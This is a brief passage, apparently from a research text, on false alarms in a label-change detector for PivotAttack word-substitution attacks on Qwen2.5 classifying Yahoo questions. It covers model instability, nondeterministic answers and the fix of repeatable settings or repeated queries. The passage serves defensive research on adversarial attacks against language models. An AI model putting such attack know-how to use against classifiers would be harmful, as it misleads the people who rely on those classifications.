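False alarms could also be more common. In the PivotAttack experiments, very small changes to Yahoo questions altered most of Qwen2.5's labels when the model worked from an instruction alone, so a label-change detector would probably flag many such questions in their original form. Some language models also give different answers when the same input is repeated, and a detector could mistake this variation for the effect of a replaced word. An operator could avoid this error by using settings that make the answers repeatable, or by asking several times, which would multiply the number of calls.
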